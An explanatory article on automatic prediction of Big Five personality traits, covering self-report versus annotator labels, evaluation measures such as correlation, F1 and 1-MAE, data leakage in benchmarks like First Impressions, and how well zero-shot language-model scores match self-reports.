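# Machine-learned predictions of the Big Five: agreement with self-reports and with annotators

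## What is being predicted: Big Five traits, self-reports and annotators' ratings

In automatic personality prediction, a computer program estimates a person's traits from data such as their social media posts, essays, recorded speech, videos or phone logs. Researchers call the field personality computing. The survey *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) dates the field to 2005, when a program first sorted writers by personality from their texts. These programs nearly always predict the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists use to describe how people differ. *A Survey of Personality Computing* (Vinciarelli and Mohammadi, 2014) reviewed 81 studies, 76 of which used the Big Five.

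Here is the sort of person who would score high on each trait:

- Openness: orders the dish nobody at the table has heard of, and enjoys arguing about abstract questions.
- Conscientiousness: does the tax return in the first week and puts the scissors back in the drawer.
- Extraversion: arrives at a party knowing no one and is soon talking to half the room.
- Agreeableness: helps a colleague move house and assumes that the late friend had a good reason.
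- Neuroticism: lies awake over a remark from lunchtime.

A person can fall anywhere between the two ends of each trait. The five traits came out of research on language. Psychologists collected the adjectives that people use about themselves and others, and looked for words that go together. For example, someone who calls a person hard-working will probably also call that person prepared, and probably not messy. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi report the objection that, because of this origin, the traits only summarise how people talk and correspond to nothing in the person. They answer that the same traits keep appearing across situations and cultures. That is decent evidence that the descriptions are stable, but it doesn't show what produces them.

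### Turning answers into a score

Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire. One free example is the 50-item form of the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of personality statements. It has ten statements per trait, and the respondent marks each one on five steps from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Agreeing with a plus-keyed statement raises the score and agreeing with a minus-keyed statement lowers it. Suppose someone answers three of the extraversion items like this:

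| Statement | Key | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | + | Moderately Accurate | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | − | Very Inaccurate | 5 |
| Start conversations | + | Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 |

The IPIP scoring rule is to add up the points, which gives 12 out of a possible 15. Over all ten items, the extraversion score ranges from 10 to 50.

The minus-keyed statements are included because some people agree with almost anything. A respondent who marks "Moderately Accurate" on every item gets 4 points on each of the five plus-keyed extraversion items and 2 on each of the five minus-keyed ones. The total is 30, the middle of the scale, so the habit cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when a scale has more items of one kind than the other. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (2017), point out that the openness scale of the original Big Five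 Inventory, a popular 44-item questionnaire, had eight plus-keyed items and only two minus-keyed ones. The same respondent would average 3.6 on that scale, against a midpoint of 3, and appear fairly open-minded.

The IPIP form measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so "Get stressed out easily" is a minus-keyed item. To get a neuroticism score, a researcher has to reverse the scale (for ten items, by subtracting the total from 60). Some training datasets also score the trait in reverse, so anyone comparing figures across papers needs to check the direction of scoring.

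### Who fills in the form

A self-report is a score calculated from the person's own answers. Someone else can also rate the person on the same statements, reworded in the third person, so that "I tend to be lazy" becomes "this person tends to be lazy". A rating by a friend, partner or relative is an informant report. An annotator is a stranger who rates the person from only a text, clip, picture or profile, and the traits the annotator attributes to the person are called apparent personality.

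These raters have very different information. People know their own fears, preferences and history, and only they can report their feelings directly. But they don't see their own behavior as others do, and they have a stake in how they answer. A job applicant, for example, has a reason to disagree with "I tend to be lazy" even if it is true.

Informants have seen a great deal of a person's behaviour, though they cannot see the person's thoughts. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled studies in which other people rated more than 44,000 individuals. Spouses and life partners in those studies had typically known the person for 19 years, and friends for a little over three.

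Annotators don't know the people they rate. Connelly and Ones use a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which a judgement is accurate only if the person does something relevant to the trait and the rater is in a position to perceive it, notices it and interprets it correctly. Extraversion has many chances to show in a short video of someone talking to a camera, but such a video almost never shows whether the speaker puts things back where they belong, however careful the annotator is.

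Whether people or those around them judge their personality more accurately seems to depend on the trait. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) predicted that people would judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others would do better on traits where one answer is flattering, such as intellect. In the study, 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them. A National Humanities Center essay, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), describes how Vazire measured anxiety without relying on anyone's opinion of the participant. Participants gave a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies to a stern-looking experimenter, and coders then looked for nervous hand and mouth movements on the video. Self-ratings matched the measured anxiety better than friends'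 ratings did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and there was no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness.

The friends and relatives in this research also rated the participants too favourably, and more favourably than the participants rated themselves, but they were better at telling the more intelligent from the less intelligent. A rater can misjudge everyone's level and still rank people in roughly the right order, and most agreement figures measure how well the order matches.

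### Correlation, reliability and convergent validity

Take five people with invented extraversion scores, one from a self-report and one from a friend.

| Person | Self-report | Friend's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 30 |
| Ben | 25 | 28 |
| Chloe | 30 | 38 |
| Dev | 35 | 36 |
| Ema | 40 | 43 |
| Average | 30 | 35 |

The correlation, r, compares each person's distance from the average in one column with the same person's distance in the other:

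r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Ana is 10 below the self-report average and 5 below the friends' average, so she adds (−10) × (−5) = 50 to the top line. The five products add up to 170. The squared distances from the average add up to 250 for the self-reports and 148 for the friends, and the square root of 250 × 148 is about 192. So r = 170/192, or 0.88. An r of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation.

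The friends' ratings are five points too high on average, but this doesn't affect r. If every friend added another ten points, r would still be 0.88. A program's predictions can likewise correlate well with self-reports and still be badly wrong about how extraverted each person is.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random measurement error. One way to estimate it is to give the same people the same questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) cites values from about 0.67 to 0.85 for Big Five questionnaires. For annotators' ratings, the usual check is whether different annotators agree about the same people. A highly reliable score may still not measure the trait it is named after. Connelly and Ones note that raters may agree because they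 share a stereotype. If every annotator takes a tidy bookshelf behind the speaker as a sign of conscientiousness, the ratings will be highly reliable even if people with tidy bookshelves are no more conscientious than others.

Convergent validity is the degree to which different measures of the same trait agree, for example two extraversion questionnaires by different authors, or a self-report and a spouse's report. How much the measures differ matters a lot, because one person's blind spots can affect both questionnaires that person fills in. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement between two people who know the person from separate parts of life. Researchers also test convergent validity when they correlate a program's output with a self-report, since the program is then one of the measures.

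### From digital material to a predicted score

In a prediction study, researchers collect material from many people and give each person or each item a trait score, called the label. They train a model to reproduce the labels from the material, then compare its output with the labels of held-out data, which was not used in training and ideally comes from new people. Without this comparison, a model could appear accurate by memorising the training data.

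Liao, Song and Gunes (2022), in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, tested fifteen models that predict Big Five traits from video or sound. For the models that use still images, they took 100 frames from each short clip, gave every frame the label of the whole clip, and trained the model to predict that label from a single frame. They then averaged the predictions for a clip's frames to get the prediction for the clip. They used one set of clips for training, a second to choose which version of each model to keep, and a third only for the reported results.

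In the zero-shot approach, researchers give a language model a text and ask for a trait score without showing it any scored examples. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a zero-shot study by Peters and Matz, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated Facebook users from their posts, and the ratings correlated at about 0.3 with the users' self-reports. Researchers use the labels in such studies only to evaluate the model, whereas they also use them for training when they build a trained model.

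Most labels come from self-reports or annotators. Informant reports are used occasionally. For example, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) mentions an experiment that combined four short texts from each of 155 Czech participants with self-reports and partners' reports.

### Two tasks that share a name

Vinciarelli and Mohammadi distinguish automatic personality recognition, which predicts self-reports from a person's behaviour, from automatic personality perception, which predicts the traits that other people attribute to the person. A person's traits leave traces in their behaviour, and observers use some of these traces as cues to form an impression. Recognition depends on how well the traces reflect the person's view of themselves, while perception depends on how observers use the cues.

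Later papers have not kept to these names. Liao and colleagues call both tasks "recognition", one of self-reported personality and the other of apparent personality. They shorten the second to APR, which Vinciarelli and Mohammadi had used for predicting self-reports. A reader who sees that a system "recognises personality" or does APR therefore still has to find out whether its labels came from self-reports or annotators.

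The best-known dataset for the first task is myPersonality. Novikov and colleagues write that Facebook users filled in a personality questionnaire inside an app and could donate their Facebook data to research. One later study counted 115,864 users with Big Five scores and English as their default language. The project stopped sharing its data with other researchers in 2018, but an extract covering 250 users was still the most reused dataset among the 220 papers in the review.

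The standard dataset for apparent personality is ChaLearn First Impressions. It contains 10,000 clips of 15 seconds each, cut from 3,060 YouTube videos of people speaking English to a camera, according to *OpenAHBU* (2026), which presents a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour and trains its personality function on the dataset. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *Explaining First Impressions* (2018) reports that each worker saw two clips and chose the person who showed a trait more strongly, or answered "I do not know", rather than giving each person a score.

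The organisers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It assigns each clip a strength s and assumes that annotators prefer clip i to clip j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Two clips of equal strength each win half the time. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. The published scores run from 0 to 1. Researchers still rely on these labels. For example, *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) uses 1,104 of the clips to build a test for language models that can process video.

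### Why neither label is the trait

A trait is a lasting pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, and no rater has seen all of it. Papers nevertheless often call the self-report the "true" personality. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi describe this as a tradition, and say that questionnaires won acceptance largely because self-reports correlated well with the ratings of spouses and relatives. That is a good reason to take self-reports seriously, but they are still measurements of a trait and not the trait itself. The IPIP instructions, for example, tell respondents to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and about the same age, so a talkative person with very talkative friends could honestly report being average.

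First Impressions scores are also relative, but to other YouTube clips, and each score describes a clip rather than a speaker. Many speakers appear in several clips, and *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) notes that the same person can have a different "ground truth" value in each. The annotators may have rated each clip correctly, since a reserved person can be lively for fifteen seconds, but a lasting trait cannot have changed between two parts of one video.

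Ratings also depend on the wording given to annotators and on the annotators' own prejudices. In First Impressions, the adjective for the high end of extraversion was "friendly", a word that *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* lists under agreeableness. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) examined the original pairwise choices, found bias in how annotators judged the people on screen, and warns that programs trained on the labels will learn it. Averaging over many annotators reduces the effect of individual quirks but doesn't remove prejudices that most of them share.

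Apparent personality is still worth predicting because people act on their impressions. The First Impressions annotators also judged whether each speaker should get a job interview, and *Explaining First Impressions* found that the trait ratings accounted for 91% of the variation in those judgements. The figure is probably so high partly because the same pool of workers supplied both. A program that reproduces such ratings might forecast fairly well how strangers will react to a job candidate on video, but an employer would need other evidence to know whether the candidate does careful work.

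## How agreement is calculated and how poor evaluation raises it

Most papers on personality prediction don't report a correlation. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 218 papers that built a prediction model, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, and found that only 32 reported a correlation. Three times as many reported classification accuracy.

| Measure | Papers that report it | Papers that report only this |
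|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 40 |
| F1 | 63 | 18 |
| Mean squared error or its root | 43 | 15 |
| Precision | 35 | 1 |
| Recall | 35 | 1 |
| Correlation | 32 | 8 |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 22 | 5 |
| R² | 17 | 1 |
| 1-MAE | 14 | 11 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 14 | 5 |

Comparing two of these papers often requires converting one measure into another, and some conversions need information that the papers leave out.

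### Correlation and R²

Unlike correlation, R² falls when every prediction is off by the same amount. It compares the squared errors of the predictions with the squared errors that someone would make by giving everybody the average score:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a person's label, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average label. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average label, and negative for worse ones. If the friends' ratings in the earlier example are treated as predictions of the five self-reports, they miss by 10, 3, 8, 1 and 3 points, and the squares of these errors add up to 183. The squared distances of the self-reports from their average add up to 250, so R² is 1 − 183/250, or 0.27. If every friend had given ten points more, R² would drop to −3.7.

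When predictions have the right average and are neither too spread out nor too bunched together, R² equals r squared, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of 0.25. R² is sometimes negative in practice. Novikov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Akrami and others trained a model on forum posts annotated by psychology students, then tested it on two sets of texts with self-reports. R² was below zero for every trait. The model may still have ranked people slightly better than chance, but we can't tell from R² alone.

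A reported "correlation" is usually the r defined earlier, but this needs checking, because some papers correlate ranks instead of scores and others correct the figure for attenuation, which raises it.

### Accuracy, and how to turn it into a correlation

To calculate accuracy, a researcher divides people into classes, usually "high" and "low" on a trait, and counts how often the model picks the right class. If labels and predictions are jointly normal (each bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them) and the researcher splits both at the median, accuracy depends only on r:

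accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The reason is visible in a plot of each person's prediction against the part of the label that the prediction doesn't explain, both in standard units. The cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any wedge from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. One line through the centre separates high from low predictions, another separates high from low labels, and the angle between them has a cosine of r. The model misclassifies everyone in the two wedges that have this angle. For r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so the two wedges take up 120 of the 360 degrees and the model misclassifies a third of the people.

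A correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of about 60%, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.8 gives 80%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The same model can therefore seem mediocre when its accuracy is reported as 67% and respectable, at least to psychologists, when its correlation is reported as 0.5.

Novikov and colleagues used a simulation to convert other measures to correlations. For each value of r from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, they drew 10 million pairs of labels and predictions with that correlation and calculated all the measures. For each published figure, they then found the simulated set with the closest value and used its correlation.

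The conversion assumes that labels and predictions are jointly normal and that the same threshold separates high from low in both. For Big Five classification results, Novikov and colleagues also assumed two classes of equal size, although they thought some imbalance was likely. A few converted results were absurd. One paper's figure for neuroticism among 250 Facebook users became a correlation of −0.43, which would mean that the model tended to predict higher neuroticism for people whose labels were lower. Novikov and colleagues suggest unequal classes as a possible reason. The converted figures are good enough for comparing groups of studies, but individual figures are not reliable to the second decimal place.

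### F1, and why each class needs its own figures

Unequal classes inflate accuracy even when nothing is converted. If 70% of the people in a dataset count as high in openness, a program that labels everyone "high" is 70% accurate.

Precision and recall give more detail. For the class "high", precision is the share of the model's "high" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the truly high people whom it finds. F1 combines them:

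F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each class has its own F1, but papers often report a single value without specifying which class it belongs to or how they averaged the two.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* shows how much a single value can conceal. Its authors asked GPT-4 and four small open models, all far behind the current ones, to judge traits zero-shot from student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts. On openness in the Facebook data, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 63%. Here are its results beside those of a program that always answers "high", which follow from the class sizes (173 high, 74 low):

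| | GPT-4 | Always "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| F1 for "high" | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Recall for "high" | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Recall for "low" | 0.24 | 0.00 |

GPT-4's F1 of 0.75 overstates how well it did. It identified only about 18 of the 74 low scorers, because it labelled most people "high", whether they were high or low scorers. The average of its two recalls is 0.515, and any program that ignores the text gets 0.5.

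F1 reached 0.5 for both classes in only 13 of the 135 such experiments, though tossing a coin would score close to that when the classes are equal in size. The best result was for agreeableness in the Facebook data, where Mistral, a small model, scored 0.60 for one class and 0.62 for the other with a long prompt that described the trait. These longer prompts almost always made the models find more of the people with a trait and fewer of the people without it. On a dataset where most people have the trait, that shift alone would raise accuracy, even if the model were no better at telling people apart.

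Measured agreement also depends on which answers are counted. The authors discarded invalid answers before scoring. With the short prompt, one model, Phi-3, gave invalid answers for more than 80% of the essays, so its score covers less than a fifth of them. The authors report this, but if a paper left it out, readers could assume that the score covered all the essays.

### Why 1-MAE flatters

Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and label. It depends on the scale, so an error of 0.5 is small for scores from 10 to 50 but large for scores from 0 to 1. When most labels lie close to the average, a model can also get a low error just by predicting values near that average.

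The usual score for the First Impressions videos is one minus the mean absolute error (1 − MAE), which papers on the dataset often call "accuracy". If the labels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the 0–1 scale, always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.15 × √(2/π), or 0.12, and a score of 0.88. The average error of a well-scaled model whose predictions correlate with the labels at r is √(1 − r²) times that. For r = 0.5, the error falls to 0.104 and the score is 0.90.

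| r | R² | Accuracy, median split | 1-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.880 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% | 0.886 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.896 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.928 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.000 |

The real dataset behaves much like this example. According to *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, always guessing the average of the training labels scores about 0.88 on the test clips. The three best teams in the second round of the 2016 competition scored 0.913, 0.912 and 0.9103 (vponcel, 2016, *Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing*). In *Explaining First Impressions*, the organisers' own models ranged from 0.884 for one that only counted words in the transcripts to 0.912 for one that used words, sound and images. Some entries in the 2017 competition did worse than the constant guess, and the lowest score for conscientiousness was 0.866.

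The winner scored only 0.03 higher than a program that never looks at the video, but the gap looks small partly because of the measure, 1-MAE. If the labels are roughly normal, a score of 0.912 corresponds to a correlation between 0.64 and 0.71, which is substantial. For the word-counting model, the same calculation gives anything from 0 to about 0.4, depending on how the 0.88 was rounded. 1-MAE can therefore give a useless model a high score, and the real differences between models appear only in the second and third decimals. *SVFAP* (2024), which tested a new way of training models on faces, likewise found that the methods differed little on this measure.

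That paper and Liao and colleagues also report the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which is stricter:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of labels + variance of predictions + squared difference between the averages)

A constant guess has a CCC of 0. The five friends' ratings have a CCC of 0.65, which would drop to 0.22 if each friend's rating were ten points higher. The visual models that Liao and colleagues tested on First Impressions had an average CCC above 0.37, which gives a much better sense of how far they were from perfect.

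*Explaining First Impressions* defines the score as one minus a *relative* error, the model's error divided by the error of guessing the mean. By that definition, a constant guess would score about 0, and 0.91 would imply a correlation above 0.99. Word counts from a 15-second transcript can't predict that well, so the published scores must be plain 1-MAE. Novikov and colleagues note that reviews have sometimes mistaken these scores for classification accuracy. The two measures are not comparable, but a reader of such a review might compare a video model's "91%" with a text model's 67% and conclude that video is far more revealing.

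### Testing on data the model has already used

All of these measures can come out too high if information about the test cases reaches the model before the test, which researchers call leakage. The crudest form is testing a model on the same data it was trained on, since a flexible enough model can fit even random labels perfectly. Novikov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag in which 6 of 23 personality studies had no separate test data. Those six did not report significantly better results, but a real difference would be easy to miss with so few studies, and some of the other 17 may also have had leakage.

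Trying many versions of a model on the test set and reporting only the best also raises agreement, though less obviously. If sixteen programs guess at random whether each of 30 people is high or low in extraversion, the best will on average be right about 66% of the time, which a reader would convert to a correlation of almost 0.5. With 2,000 people, the best would be right only about 52% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing between versions on a separate validation set. The First Impressions organisers limited it by withholding the test labels and allowing each team five submissions. Many later papers have used the same test clips, including *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025), which kept the original split of 6,000 training, 2,000 validation and 2,000 test clips.

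Only 44 of the 218 papers stated that they had kept training, validation and test data separate. Of these, 16 reported only error measures that Novikov and colleagues could not convert to correlations, and 13 of those 16 used First Impressions. A few more exclusions left 24 papers, from which they took their upper limits of 0.42 to 0.48 for predicting self-reports.

The most surprising results among the 24 come from Suhartono and colleagues (2017), who classified Indonesian Twitter users as high or low on each trait, using psychologists' judgements of the tweets as labels. Their accuracy was between 95% and 100%. Novikov and colleagues point out that even people who take the same questionnaire twice don't get exactly the same scores. Suhartono's team tried sixteen combinations of settings on 30 test users, so the best result could be partly luck. But such luck cannot raise a poor model's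 accuracy to 100%, so there was probably some other leak or error.

Four years later, members of the same group tried again in *Personality Modelling of Indonesian Twitter Users with XGBoost* (Ong, Rahmanto and colleagues, 2021). They took 250 of the original 359 users and had three psychologists label each one. By their account, the earlier study had used one psychologist. They trained the same type of algorithm on 200 users and held out 50. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random high scorer above a random low scorer, so 0.5 is chance. To choose settings, they tried 135 combinations with cross-validation, training on part of the 200 users, testing on the rest, and rotating the parts.

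| Trait | Best of 135 combinations in cross-validation | 50 held-out users |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Agreeableness | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Neuroticism | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Every figure fell on the new users. The conscientiousness model labelled all 50 "low". Since 47 were low, it was 94% accurate, and a paper that reported only accuracy could have presented it as the best of the five. The new labels changed the task a little, and 50 users are too few for precise estimates, so the gap between the 2017 and 2021 results is only a rough measure of leakage. Still, it is hard to believe that better labels would have lowered a genuine 95% this far.

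### Leaks before the split, and missing people in the middle

Leakage can also happen before anyone trains a model. Suppose a researcher has posts from 250 people, checks 10,000 words for correlation with extraversion, keeps the best few dozen, and only then sets some people aside for testing. Even if no word had anything to do with extraversion, the strongest correlation would be about 0.24 by chance. Because the researcher used the test people's data to select the words, the chance correlations are also present in the test data, and the model will appear to work. Selecting words using only the training people's data prevents this.

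Novikov and colleagues excluded one study because its preprocessing depended on the whole dataset, and they were unsure about two others. One reported correlations above 0.6 for all five traits using Facebook text, and the other reported a correlation of 0.75 for neuroticism using physiological sensors. Both studies transformed their data before classification, and it is unclear from the papers whether the test cases were used in the transformation. Both results are far above the rest of the field, which makes a leak from the test cases more likely but doesn't prove one.

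Some researchers drop everyone with a middling score, which makes the task easier without any leakage. A model with a correlation of 0.5 classifies 67% of people correctly with a median split. If the researchers keep only the top and bottom quarters, the same model classifies 76% correctly, and the correlation among the remaining people is 0.62. A reader who didn't know that half the sample had been dropped and applied the median-split formula to the 76% would get a correlation of 0.73. The 76% figure may be correct for extreme scorers, but the model would be much less accurate on the general public.

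### The same person on both sides

The official split of the First Impressions clips leaks data between sets because the organisers cut most of the original videos into several clips and then divided the clips without keeping those from the same video together. *Explaining First Impressions* reports that 83.7% of validation clips and 84% of test clips come from a video that also has a clip in the training set. In a separate count, *Background Hardly Matters* (2019) found that 83% of the test clips come from the same videos as 46% of the training clips.

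A model can therefore do well on a test clip by recognising the speaker, the room or the sound of the microphone and repeating roughly the score it learned for the other clip. Two clips of one person on one afternoon usually make similar impressions, though their labels are not identical. In one of the systems in *Explaining First Impressions*, a component that used only the first frame of each video, including both face and background, scored about 0.89 on the validation clips. It may have learned that annotators associate certain kinds of room with conscientious people, or it may have remembered particular rooms, and the two can't be told apart from these scores. *Background Hardly Matters* describes the overlap as a confound for this reason.

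Neither count shows how much the overlap raises the scores. To measure that, researchers would have to put all of each speaker's clips on the same side of the training-test split, retrain the models and compare the scores. The overlap matters less for language models that researchers only test on the clips, as in *Perception or Prejudice*, provided the models never saw the training labels.

Other datasets may have the same problem. Novikov and colleagues warn about a popular collection of about 2,500 student essays, because the two papers that might be its source both describe collecting at least two essays per student. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* lists the same collection as 2,467 texts by 2,467 different users. If that user count is wrong, some of the accuracy reported on these essays since 2005 could come from recognising a student's style.

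## How closely predictions match self-reports

In studies without an obvious leak, most correlations between predicted and self-reported traits lie between 0.2 and 0.5. Correlations of this size are useful for describing groups, but reveal rather little about one person. Even at 0.5, the typical error is only 13% smaller than if everyone were given the average score. Language models haven't clearly produced higher correlations, although one recent study reports 0.72.

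### Likes, posts and phone logs

Early programs often predicted personality from Facebook Likes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, write that such methods looked promising but raised privacy concerns, most notably in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Other researchers used people's writing, including Park and others, who in 2015 published a model trained on social media posts. Its predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.26 to 0.41, with an average of 0.37, according to Peters and Matz (2023) in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*.

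Novikov and colleagues list results for many other kinds of material. The results below are for self-reports and come from the 24 papers left after their screening. Figures marked "approximate" are converted.

| Material | O | C | E | A | N | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook text | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Exact, but corrected for measurement error |
| Several kinds of social network data | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Approximate |
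| Tweets | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Exact |
| Images posted online | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.42 | Exact |
| Social network subscriptions | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Approximate |
| Phone activity | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Exact |
| Favourite pictures on Flickr | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 | Approximate |
| Images of handwritten essays | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | Approximate |

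Of the data sources in the table, subscriptions are the most similar to Likes. The phone figures come from Stachl and others (2020), whose dataset covers 624 people. Phone activity predicted extraversion about as well as tweets or subscriptions did, but hardly predicted agreeableness at all. That makes sense, since phone logs record how often someone contacts other people but not how kindly. Handwriting and the transcribed text of the same essays both predicted almost nothing.

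The upper limits of 0.42 to 0.48 that Novikov and colleagues consider credible come from very few of these rows. The limit for openness comes from the Facebook text study by Lynn and others (2020). The limits for conscientiousness and extraversion come from Wei and others (2017), who combined several kinds of social network data, and the limit for neuroticism comes from the tweets and the posted images. The best remaining figure for agreeableness is 0.41, slightly below the range.

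None of the first three limits is an ordinary correlation that someone observed. Lynn and others corrected theirs for attenuation, which means that they estimated what the correlation would be if the measures had no random error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.38 to 0.48. Wei and others classified only people with extreme scores, so the correlation behind their results depends on the simulation and its assumptions. The table includes only each study's best result on each dataset, so it is a fair guide to what researchers had achieved by 2020 but not to what a new model would typically achieve. A 2024 meta-analysis of 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction found a pooled correlation of 0.30. The corresponding correlations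 for human judges ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness.

### Zero-shot scores from Facebook posts

All of those programs learned from scored examples. Peters and Matz instead ran a zero-shot test, using 1,000 adults from the myPersonality data who had completed a 100-item IPIP questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. The updates averaged 17 words, for about 3,400 words per person. Peters and Matz gave the updates to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20 and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. They then averaged the scores over the batches and three repetitions.

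The average correlation with self-reports was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26), but the differences between traits and between the two models were within the range of chance. The average across both models was 0.29. With 1,000 people, a correlation of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.35.

Both models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than they rated themselves. Such shifts in the average do not affect correlations. A bigger concern is that the models may have guessed users' gender and applied a stereotype. Both models gave women much higher agreeableness scores than men, while the gap in the self-reports was small. Peters and Matz therefore standardised the predicted scores within each gender, which removes any difference between the average man and the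 average woman, and the correlations hardly changed. The same check for age gave the same result, so the predictions also captured differences among people of the same gender and among people of similar age.

### Zero-shot scores from interviews

Interviews should be better material than status updates, since people talk at length about their own lives. A team at Kent State University has tested this in several papers on one set of interviews. The participants were 555 adults from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. Of these, 518 had completed the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two items per trait. Interviewees answered up to five open questions, such as what they had done the day before or how they coped with a hard experience, with up to three minutes for each. Transcripts averaged almost 3,000 words.

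Predictions from conversations matched self-reports much less closely than predictions from Facebook posts. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for GPT-4.1 mini on conscientiousness. Its correlations for the other four traits were between 0.02 and 0.13. The maximum of 0.27 in the abstract is for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". Asking the models to reason step by step before scoring didn't help.

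Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score 50 of the participants three times, and its scores barely changed. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores are identical, ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. Inconsistent scoring therefore can't explain why the predictions agreed so little with the participants' self-reports, and averaging more runs would hardly have improved the agreement.

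Part of the problem may be how the team prepared the text. In the December 2025 paper, Zhu and colleagues describe lowercasing the transcripts and removing punctuation and "stopwords", using a standard list from the programming library NLTK. Stopwords are very common words that older text programs could do without. But the NLTK list includes "I", "no" and "not", so "I'm not a worrier" would lose its "not". A language model depends on those words more than a program that counts vocabulary does.

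That can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts as conversations, with the interviewer's questions left in. Its predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.16 for conscientiousness and between −0.09 and 0.07 for the other four traits.

### Diaries, streams of thought and guided chats

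Other researchers have had better results with zero-shot scoring of speech. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score transcripts from two samples. People in one sample said whatever came into their minds, and people in the other kept daily video diaries. They report that the models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and at least as well as scores from models trained for the purpose. The seven models differed from one another, and their average agreed best with self-reports.

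Differences in the prompts may have contributed to the gap, but they probably don't account for all of it. According to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, the researchers asked the models to answer personality questions the way each person would. The Kent State team mostly asked for a trait score directly, but the correlations were just as low when they asked for answers to the ten BFI-10 items.

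The release opens with the suggestion that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The researchers did not test the models against judgements by friends or family, as the release states further down. The comparison uses figures from other studies of other people, so it can't show whether a model would judge a participant more accurately than that person's own family or friends would. The two samples together had a little over 160 people. Even if all of them had been in one analysis, a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.52.

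*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* had the model lead the conversation. Its 33 participants held 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and a second instance of a language model scored all the transcripts together. The scores' correlations with a 50-item questionnaire averaged 0.46, well above those for Facebook posts.

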